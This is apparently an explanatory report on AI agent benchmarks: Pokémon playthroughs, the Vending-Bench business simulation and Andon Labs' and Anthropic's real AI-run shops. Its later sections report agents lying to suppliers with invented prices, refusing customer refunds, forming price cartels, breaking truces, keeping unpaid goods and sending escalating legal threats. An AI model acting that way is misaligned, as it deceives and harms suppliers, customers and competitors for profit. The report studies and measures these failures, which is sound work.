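A third stream showed OpenAI's models playing Pokémon Red. GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps in August 2025, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Gemini had taken 36,801 actions to finish Pokémon Blue the second time, but the projects count steps differently, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models.

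Step counts alone can be misleading when comparing how quickly models play. According to an OpenAI forum thread, *Livestream*, o3 won its first badge after 710 steps and about 12 hours, or roughly one step a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 5,000 steps. The thread doesn't give a time for Claude, but Claude's stream ran at about one action every 14 seconds in early 2025, so 5,000 steps would take around 20 hours. By this rough estimate, Claude needed seven times as many steps as o3 but less than twice as many hours.

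Gemini's second run at Blue took half as many hours as its first but only about a third as many actions, because the average action took 40 seconds instead of 28. The first run's total is a little low because the stream's counter was off for roughly the first 48 hours. An action takes longer if the model reasons for longer, queues more buttons, consults a helper or waits for a busy server. All of these delays add to the hours, but most don't add to the action count.

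The drop from o3's 18,184 steps to GPT-5's 6,470 is more informative than a comparison between projects, but it measures the difference between the models only if the harness stayed the same. *GPT-5 Conquers Pokémon Crystal & Google Translate Gets Gemini-Powered Upgrade*, a reposted news digest, reports that GPT-5 finished Crystal in 202 hours. Gemini 3 Pro took 17 days, or about 408 hours, including server downtime. The two models used different harnesses, so the shorter time does not show that GPT-5 is the better player.

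### A timed race to the first gym

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, tried to fix this by giving everyone the same task and timing them the same way. Their competition ran from July to December 2025 for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In one part, agents had to play Pokémon Emerald from the start until they beat the first gym leader, Roxanne. The organisers divided the route into 15 milestones and ranked agents by how many they reached, then by time, and then by number of actions.

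The game sends each agent the picture and basic facts about its team, such as health and levels, but no information about items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles. It also keeps running while the agent thinks, which puts slow models at a disadvantage. Entrants could build whatever harness they liked. Karten and colleagues also tested several well-known models in their own harness, which had a route-finder and helpers for battles and planning.

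| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Fastest human tested | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team (trained specialist) | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry run by a language model | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness (average) | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness (range) | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |
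| Leading models without a harness | Almost no progress |

The best language-model entry was only seven minutes slower than the average human on this part of the game, so that gap had nearly closed by the end of 2025. The entry still took about five times as long as the fastest human. It also relied on a standard program to find routes, which is one of the hardest tasks for models.

The winning team instead used a language model to split the route into small goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing well over many attempts. The resulting agent needed 1,608 steps, compared with 649 for the team ranked fifth by time, but it took far less time over each action than a language model. Karten and colleagues conclude that specialist systems still beat general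 models at Pokémon. For forecasts of general AI, however, the relevant result is how well a model plays without training on the route.

Both the model and the harness made a large difference in these tests. In the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash was several times faster than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the harness could also determine whether a model finished at all. Even models that succeeded in the organisers' harness lost track of where they were in the story when run in general programming tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. In the coding tests described earlier, three harnesses of that type hardly affected success, so those results would have been a bad guide to the harness's effect in Pokémon.

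Repeated runs also suggest how much luck matters. Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and route. A single race between two models could therefore exaggerate or hide a threefold difference. In Zhang's race, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges before Gemini 2.5 Pro won its fifth, a bigger lead than luck of this size would easily produce. But 2.5 Pro lost much of its time in one place, so another run might have given a very different ratio. Bradshaw thought a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and there would be newer models by then.

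In another part of the competition, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' battle results with their scores on standard tests. The correlation averaged 0.45 and never exceeded 0.77, and several models that did very well on the tests did badly in battles. This fits the original puzzle about models that pass expert exams and fail at children's games, though battles test tactics more than navigation.

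### Fable 5 and the claim of vision alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5, a model from a tier above Opus, had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, using "only raw game screenshots". The company said earlier Claude models had needed a complicated harness. Opus 4.7 had finished Red only a month before, with text from the game's memory and a zoom tool. If Fable 5 really needed only screenshots, many of the aids in this section had become unnecessary for FireRed.

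Anthropic released a time-lapse video but did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. It described the harness as minimal without defining the word. Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a harness, tried to check Anthropic's claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). He had looked at nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that gave the model screenshots alone. Others that claimed to be vision-only read coordinates or dialogue from the game's memory.

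Hu's harness gives Fable 5 one screenshot per turn and the text of its own notes, and the model can press buttons or rewrite the notes. The harness compacts the history every 20 turns and provides no map, route-finder or critic. The game was a Chinese fan translation because that was the copy Hu had.

On 13 July 2026 Fable 5 beat the first gym leader after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, when it had cost $73.50 and Fable 5 was on the road to Mt. Moon. The model repeatedly walked into walls it had already encountered, but it also learned from some mistakes. After bumping into a ledge on the first route, it wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards and never tried to climb one again.

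This supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that Fable 5 can navigate the early game by sight. Hu goes further and calls finishing the game a matter of budget. One badge may not be enough to show this, since Claude Opus 4.6 got through most of Pokémon Red quickly and then spent months in Victory Road. Hu's cost estimate is also uncertain. He expects a full game to take tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars, partly because 2,000 turns moved the in-game clock by only 19 minutes. At that rate, a 25-hour game would take about 158,000 turns and $5,800. But he later estimates that the run covered a tenth of the story, which implies 20,000 turns and about $735 for the full game. The 19 minutes are also hard to reconcile with his statement that the game ran without pausing through a session of nearly seven hours.

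A second run, on Pokémon Sapphire, allows a rough comparison with the NeurIPS competition because Sapphire shares its region and its first gym leader, Roxanne, with Emerald. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that the model beat Roxanne at about turn 1,110, or roughly four hours at the session's average pace. That is about three times as long as the average human took in the competition, but faster than any of Sonnet 4.5's runs, even though Sonnet 4.5 had a route-finder and several helpers. The games differ, and so does the way time was measured. Still, Karten and colleagues had found in March that leading models got almost nowhere without a harness, and by August a model with little more than a notebook could finish nearly the same stretch of the game.

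Fable 5 needed 38% fewer turns to earn its first badge in Sapphire than in FireRed. Hu credits two changes to the harness, which no longer told the model what to put in its notes or advised it to keep button sequences short. Fable 5 pressed an average of 4.26 buttons per turn in Sapphire, up from 3.34 in FireRed. Multiplying those averages by the number of turns gives about 6,000 presses to the badge in FireRed and 4,700 in Sapphire, a drop of about a fifth. So roughly half of the apparent speedup may come from pressing more buttons per turn, and the rest could be due to better notes, the different game or luck.

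### Playing from a remembered guide

Hu was ready to publish the FireRed result as a success until he read the model's reasoning, which included details the game had not yet shown it. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote that it should go to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel for another 141 turns. Later, the model recognised an ordinary trainer as the boy on Route 3 with a famous line about shorts, and tried to remember which Pokémon he had. The screen was in Chinese, but the model's notes and reasoning used the English names, including 304 mentions of Viridian.

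Hu had told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. This probably could not have worked, because a model can't choose to forget what it has learned, and it needs some of that knowledge to recognise even a menu or a health bar. Fable 5 mostly treated its memories as guesses and checked them against the screen, but knowing the next destination still saves a player a lot of wandering. In Sapphire, the model also predicted a scene in the woods before entering them and listed the errands that would follow the first badge.

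Zhang, by contrast, thought a similar instruction in his Crystal race could suppress what the model had learned. Gemini 3 Pro struggled with a puzzle involving shutters but usually knew the solution when he asked about it in a separate chat. Readers in a Hacker News discussion of the race doubted his explanation, and one suggested testing it by moving the solution inside the game. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro may have failed to apply something it knew, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro misused Full Heal even though it knew what the item did when asked.

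It is harder to tell whether the companies trained their models on Pokémon specifically. A reader in that discussion thought Google very likely had, because its chief executive had publicised Gemini's earlier run. Hu found Fable 5's precise recall of FireRed suspicious, but noted that larger models generally recall more. He proposed asking models from several companies the same obscure questions about FireRed. If they all answer correctly, ordinary web text is the more likely source.

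Hu first tested the effect of memory by having Fable 5 play Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. The model recalled only an outline of the plot. It played for 763 turns, restarted three times and never got across Route 29, the first road in the game. Hu concluded that its fluency depends on how much it remembers. That may be right, but Crystal, an older game for a less powerful console, also has smaller and cruder graphics, so memory was not the only difference. Fable 5 also understood the obstacle, a row of ledges, but couldn't find the way round it, and remembering the story in more detail would not obviously have helped.

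The failure also weakens one of Hu's comparisons. He says the FireRed run is in a different league from earlier results, in which leading models got through less than 1% of a Pokémon game from raw screenshots. But those results were for Crystal, where Fable 5 also did badly.

### A game that nobody had written a guide to

Hu's next test was harder to pass from memory. In *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), he gave Fable 5 the Chinese translation of Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a ROM hack (a fan-made alteration of an official game) in which the player joins the villains. The translation had only come out in January 2026, and Hu considered the game essentially absent from the training data. Fable 5 again had 2,000 turns, with only screenshots and notes.

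| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 turns | First badge, then part of Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need for the same progress | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

The model got about a third as far in the fan-made game as in FireRed, measured by how long a person would need to reach the same point. Hu also reports that it completed 10% of FireRed's story and 1% of the fan-made game. This gap is wider mostly because the fan-made game is much longer.

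Fable 5 made progress in the unfamiliar game. It learned the menus, lost a battle to another recruit, trained, and won the rematch with a plan from its notes. Its screenshots repeated 11% of the time, compared with 8% in FireRed, so it was not just walking in circles. The early Claude models, by contrast, could spend days acting on a false belief in a game they had read about.

But it was poor at finding its way. At turn 456, the model walked past a Pokémon Center, the healing building found in most towns. More than 1,100 turns later, a character asked it to visit a cook in that building. Its notes recorded the request correctly, but it went back to the villains' base instead, and it was still guessing where the town was when the run ended. It had started to draw a map in its notes, in its own notation, but the map did not include the Pokémon Center. Zhang's text map would have supplied much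 of the missing information, so navigation seems to be the part of the harness that even Fable 5 still needed in an unfamiliar place.

Hu alone produced the results for FireRed, Sapphire, Crystal and Team Rocket Edition, and reported one session per game. He published the code and logs so that others can check them, but a repeat could give a very different result, as Sonnet 4.5's threefold spread shows. The fan-made game also starts in a warehouse maze that is much harder than FireRed's opening town. Hu calls the harness the same in both tests, although he had changed two of its rules for Sapphire in between. The threefold drop is therefore a rough estimate of the combined effect of lost memory and a harder map, and no one can yet say how much each contributed.

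Hu plans to separate them by rearranging the map of FireRed while leaving the graphics and rules alone. A model that relies on a remembered route should then do worse than one that reads the screen, because the remembered route will be wrong. Researchers have also begun to build tests around fan-made games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), released in September, includes Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, which keep the controls and screen format of official games but take place in new regions. Brown also adds a new Pokémon type, which changes which attacks work against which opponents, so a model that relies on memory will sometimes choose badly in battle. However, both games have been online for years and may also be covered in a model's training data, so a newly rearranged map would be a stricter test.

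## Profits in a repeated vending-machine simulation

Most of the Pokémon evidence comes from single runs in harnesses that kept changing. The vending-machine simulation is better controlled because every model runs the same business, about five times each. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the San Francisco agent-testing company Andon Labs, published the first results in February 2025. They released a harder version later that year, so there are two separate series of results.

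### How the simulated business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine's spot. To make money, it has to order goods from wholesalers by email, move them from storage to the machine, set prices and collect the cash. In the first version, each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold and whether it has new email. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

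The agent has to delegate the physical part of this work to a second agent, which stands in for a person or robot at the machine. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones.

When the agent emails a supplier, it gets a reply only if the address belongs to a real wholesaler. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the reply using search results about that company's products. The goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

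The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o estimates a normal price, how many the machine would sell per day at that price, and how strongly sales respond to a change in price (the price elasticity). If a drink normally sells ten a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1, raising its price by 25% to $2.50 would cut sales by about a quarter. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weather, the month and the day of the week, and adds some random noise. A good variety of products raises sales, but having too many cuts them by up to half. Sales can't exceed the stock in the machine.

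### Means and minimums in the first version

Backlund and Petersson scored each run by net worth, which is the sum of the agent's cash, any cash still in the machine, and what the agent paid for its unsold stock. The table shows some of their results.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
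| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest mean, but o3-mini made a profit in four runs out of five, compared with Sonnet's three. Sonnet's mean was higher because its good runs made large profits. In the best one, it tracked how fast each product was selling and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human never discovered. In its worst run, it sold nothing and lost $24 to twelve daily fees.

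Most of the collapses began when the agent misread a delivery date. It tried to stock the goods first thing in the morning on the expected date, although they might not arrive until later in the day, and the second agent reported an error.

The models reacted to such errors in strange ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, concluded that the supplier had cheated it, and sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini began writing about a tool instead of calling it, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Recoveries were rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered once after declaring its business a failure and doing nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It rechecked the date on an old email, concluded correctly that the goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

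Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500, it sold only slightly more, and the results varied too much to be sure of even that. Removing the daily fee didn't increase its sales either. Without the fee, the agent tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

The human result is a weak baseline. The participant had never seen the task before and completed only 67 simulated days in five hours, making about $5 of profit a day. The participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played, which is plausible but untested.

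### What version 2 changed

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs its business for a full simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. This takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, whereas the first version stopped every run at 2,000. Conditions are also harder, partly because of what the company had learned from running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, and even honest ones expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. But the agent has better tools for keeping notes and setting reminders than it had in the first version.

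The score also changed, and is now the amount of money in the agent's account at the end of the year, so unsold stock adds nothing to it.

The change from net worth to cash is enough to make it impossible to join the two series. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini in the first version, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and a different run had the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from storage, so its wealth built up as unsold snacks and drinks. By the new measure, at least four of Sonnet's five runs would have failed to make a profit, though Sonnet might have bought less if it had been told that only cash would count. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of $574 on version 2 is therefore not necessarily worse than Sonnet's $2,218 on version 1, although it would look like a steep fall on a single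 chart.

Some early failures on version 2 were more ordinary than the previous ones, which included reporting a $2 fee to the FBI. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports Andon's finding that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before it had the details of the order, and the company turned out to have closed. It also overpaid for stock, buying soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

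### Final balances on version 2

The table gives average final balances for selected models. The figures for September's GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Released | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | $574 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
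| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Below Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | $9,047 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
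| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

Press reports have mistaken Opus 5's $11,182 for a result from the Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version of the simulation, in which several agents have machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the figure as Opus 5's winning balance in an Arena round, but Andon Labs lists it on the single-player leaderboard as an average of five runs. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, GPT-5.6 Sol won that round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Arena balances don't belong in the table because they depend on which other agents are competing.

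Opus 5 may not have improved on Opus 4.7. Its average was $245 higher, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so chance could easily account for the difference. Astra's lead over Opus 4.7 is probably real, because at about $4,600 it is much larger than either model's margin of error.

The margins also help to show whether the early collapses have stopped, which the averages alone can't. If one of Astra's five runs had ended back at $500, the other four would have had to average about $19,270. The standard error (a common measure of the uncertainty in an average) would then have been at least $3,750, but Astra's margin is only $1,074. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives at least $2,670, again more than its margin. If the margins are standard deviations instead, the conclusion still holds, because a standard deviation would be even larger. The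 agents must therefore have finished all ten runs with more money than they started with, unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its worst run.

That is good evidence that the best models have overcome the unreliability of 2025, at least in this simulation. But Grok 4.3, a later model from Elon Musk's xAI, lost nearly all of its starting $500 and finished with an average of $35. Its successors Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 finished with $3,887 and $9,047.

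Spending more on computing doesn't guarantee higher earnings. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees to OpenAI, while one with Astra costs $810. Opus 5.5 costs $476 and earns less than either. Deducting these fees from the agents' earnings would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to $380.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the results of the models that set a new record, and the line rises by $822 a month. The fit is close, but records can only go up, and the line leaves out every model that did not set one. It shows how fast the best available model has improved at running the shop. Predicting whether the next model will do better than the last one also requires the results that were left out.

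### Newer Claude models that earned less

Opus 4.8 came out about a month after Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. The post doesn't give its balance. In late September, neither Opus 4.8 nor Fable 5 was in the leaderboard's top ten, and the tenth-place model had $7,343.

A final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly, as *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, points out. Andon Labs therefore looked at what Opus 4.8 had done, and found mistakes it associated with much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership", about as much as a good model earns in a year. It also negotiated poorly, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained,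 and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it charged far more for a Coke than its rivals did and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, describing this in its reasoning as "premium positioning".

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the test with Opus 4.8 set to High reasoning effort instead of Max, which shortens the model's reasoning. Opus 4.8 did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

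Andon hypothesizes that reasoning for longer made the model more forgetful. Longer reasoning fills the context window sooner, so the harness has to compact the history more often. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, and its history went through more than twice as many compactions. It rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run and kept about a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE", as an agent might well do if it kept losing track of what it had written.

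But compaction can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 at High used about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at Max and still earned less. Before the release, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, for example against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. A model that is easier to manipulate would probably also lose more money to dishonest suppliers, regardless of how much it remembers, but that would not explain the empty machine. Giving the model a larger context window while keeping the effort at Max would test the compaction hypothesis directly. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window, but it was a much weaker model.

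The results for Fable 5, a model from the tier above Opus, are harder to explain. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and that its profits stayed in roughly the same range across all runs. If long reasoning and frequent compaction had been the problem, lowering the effort should have helped, as it did with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, though it set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another of Andon's tests.

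None of the Claude models in the table released since April 2026 has beaten Opus 4.7 by more than chance could explain. Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, about as much as Gemini 3 Pro made ten months earlier. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that difference is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's result and may be partly luck.

Over the same months, OpenAI's best average roughly doubled, from $7,524 with GPT-5.5 to $15,515 with Astra. Higher scores were evidently still possible, so the stall seems to come from the Claude models rather than the task. It might be a side effect of training for other goals, but nobody outside Anthropic can check that. A business that upgraded from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at the same effort setting would have got a model that was worse at running a shop.

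### The $63,000 estimate

The test is scored in dollars and has no obvious maximum, so Andon Labs estimated what a good strategy could earn: $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. The exact product is $62,212, or about $62,700 with the starting $500. The estimate includes no earnings from the other 63 days of the year, presumably because a new owner needs time to learn what sells.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach, and concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the $63,000 is a calculation, and no human result for version 2 seems to have been published. The one person who tried version 1 made about $5 a day, and the estimate assumes a player who makes forty times as much. That person was a beginner and would surely have improved with practice,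 but at the same pace they would have finished a year with about $2,400, less than a sixth of Astra's balance, even though version 1 had no dishonest suppliers.

Whether $206 a day is realistic depends mostly on what the agent sells. If version 2 uses the same twelve-slot machine as version 1, each slot has to make about $17 in profit a day. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run, the top earner was Red Bull, which sold six or seven cans a day and cost $1.95 a can to reorder. To make $17 from seven cans, Sonnet would have had to charge about $4.40 each without losing any customers. The other eleven slots would have had to do equally well, so ordinary drinks and snacks are unlikely to be enough.

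The agent chooses its own products, so it could make $63,000 easier to reach by selling more expensive ones. If an item costs the agent $5 and sells for $10, each slot needs only three or four sales a day. But demand in the first version depended on GPT-4o's guesses about what people would buy from a vending machine at a given price. If version 2 works the same way, the estimate depends on how accurate those guesses are, and a strategy that earned $63,000 in the simulation might fail with real customers.

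The estimate also assumes that sales continue at the full rate for ten months. Version 2 has late deliveries and failing suppliers, so an agent would need spare stock and several suppliers for each product. But an agent might earn more than $63,000 by finding better products or negotiating lower prices than Andon Labs allowed for.

Astra made an average of about $41 a day over the year. Its result is far above that of the only human who has played either version, but only about a quarter of the way to Andon's estimate. The comparison with the estimate shows that much more money can be made in the simulation, but not that a skilled person would make it.

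### How much of the profit came from misconduct

The instructions in version 2 tell the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. Several of the highest-scoring models lied, refused refunds or fixed prices to increase their balances. If much of the improvement since 2025 came from such behaviour, the higher scores would be weaker evidence that models have become good at running a business.

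Price-fixing can't have contributed to the balances in the table, because an agent playing alone has no competitors to collude with. It was common in the Arena. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it also broke 11 truces. The article's opening summary mentions the truces alongside the model's record balance, but that record came from the single-player version.

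In either version, a model can gain by refusing refunds. By one estimate, this was worth at most $424 a run. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a similar figure from the model's own notes, in which Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games.

Subtracting the $424 in refunds would remove most of Opus 4.6's $494 lead over GPT-5.5 in the single-player version, though that lead was already doubtful because both results have margins of error above $1,300. The refunds hardly affect the larger differences. They would account for at most an eighth of Opus 4.7's lead of about $3,400 over GPT-5.5, and they could not explain much of the rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro's $574 to Opus 5's $11,182.

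Refusing refunds may also be more profitable in the simulation than it would be in a real shop. Andon Labs lists price, season and weather among the factors that affect sales, but not the shop's reputation. A real owner who never gave refunds would probably lose some customers.

Lying to suppliers could be worth much more, since it lowers the cost of everything the agent sells. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied repeatedly. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's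 prices.

The discount on the soda was 26%. An agent that got the same discount on $5,000 of stock a year would save $1,300, about three times the estimated value of refusing refunds. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount with a false claim. But these savings are not all due to the lies, because suppliers in version 2 expect to negotiate, and an agent that had asked for $1.00 a can without lying might have got it.

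Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 paid twice as much for its goods as Opus 4.7, which invented quotes from other suppliers. Honesty may explain some of that difference, but Opus 4.8 also hurt its profits in ways unrelated to honesty, by sending money to obvious frauds and leaving its machine empty.

The GPT models are better evidence that an agent can do well without cheating. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers and refunded every customer, yet in the Arena it beat Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds. Andon Labs did see GPT-5.5 take part in some price cartels, though in a later set of games it refused every invitation to join one. Astra, which has the highest balance of all, never lied, according to Andon Labs. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid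 for, and still made about $1,100 less than Astra.

Comparing different models doesn't show how much any one of them gained by cheating. Andon Labs could measure this by rerunning Opus 5 with an instruction to pay valid refunds and quote only real prices. Its balance might fall by well over $424 if invented quotes were getting it most of its discounts. But Astra's balance of $15,515 shows that a high score doesn't require dishonesty.

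## Shops run by AI with real money

In the simulation, the best models went from making almost nothing to $15,000 a year. Andon Labs has also let language models run real vending machines, a gift shop and a café, which tests whether any of that improvement carries over to real businesses. The evidence is weaker than the simulation's because each business is a single case, and its owners kept changing the model, tools and instructions while it ran. But these businesses have real customers, some of whom try to cheat.

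### An office shop that stopped losing money

In the first phase of Project Vend, in early 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop from a fridge in its San Francisco office, under the name Claudius. Employees asked for products on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money, and Anthropic attributes the steepest drop in the shop's value to Claudius buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then wanted one too, and Claudius had quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

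Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and its stock list always showed what each item had cost. It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, take customers' payments before ordering, and set itself reminders. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

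Anthropic also added two agents to work with Claudius. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, stress balls and other branded goods. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as this phase went on. The profit figure combines all the locations, so profits at one could hide losses at another. Anthropic doesn't say in its written account which costs the figure includes. It may leave out the cost of running the models, the machines themselves or the labour of stocking them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers its office machines, mentions a fee for help with ordering and restocking, so the figure may include some of the labour.

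These costs matter because the business was tiny. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and put the quarter's revenue so far at $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000. An hour of paid help a day at $20 would cost about $1,800 a quarter. (Cash also got the remaining gap wrong by $63.55.)

### Models, procedures and people

Anthropic lists the newer models as a major change but doesn't estimate how much they contributed. It says one of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before responding to a request for it. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Better prompts also made Claudius less willing to give unwise discounts.

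The chief executive, Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Unlike the critic in the early Pokémon runs, which only had to spot repetition, Cash had to judge whether a customer deserved a refund, and neither it nor Claudius was good at that.

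Clothius did better, and Anthropic attributes this partly to Clothius having a separate job. It made a profit on some tungsten cubes, though this became much easier after people at Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine and stopped paying others to engrave the cubes.

People also kept the agents from making bad decisions. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The customers, who were Anthropic staff, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain part of the better margin.

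Judging by the August safety report, the first model upgrade does not seem to have made the shops meaningfully profitable on its own. By then Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, apparently including Anthropic's, since an email quoted in the report carries the name of its shop. The machines had taken more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's staff.

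One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including $50 of store credit. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Another ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and the agent accepted. It later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. The agent cancelled the orders only after someone asked whether it could afford the promotion and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

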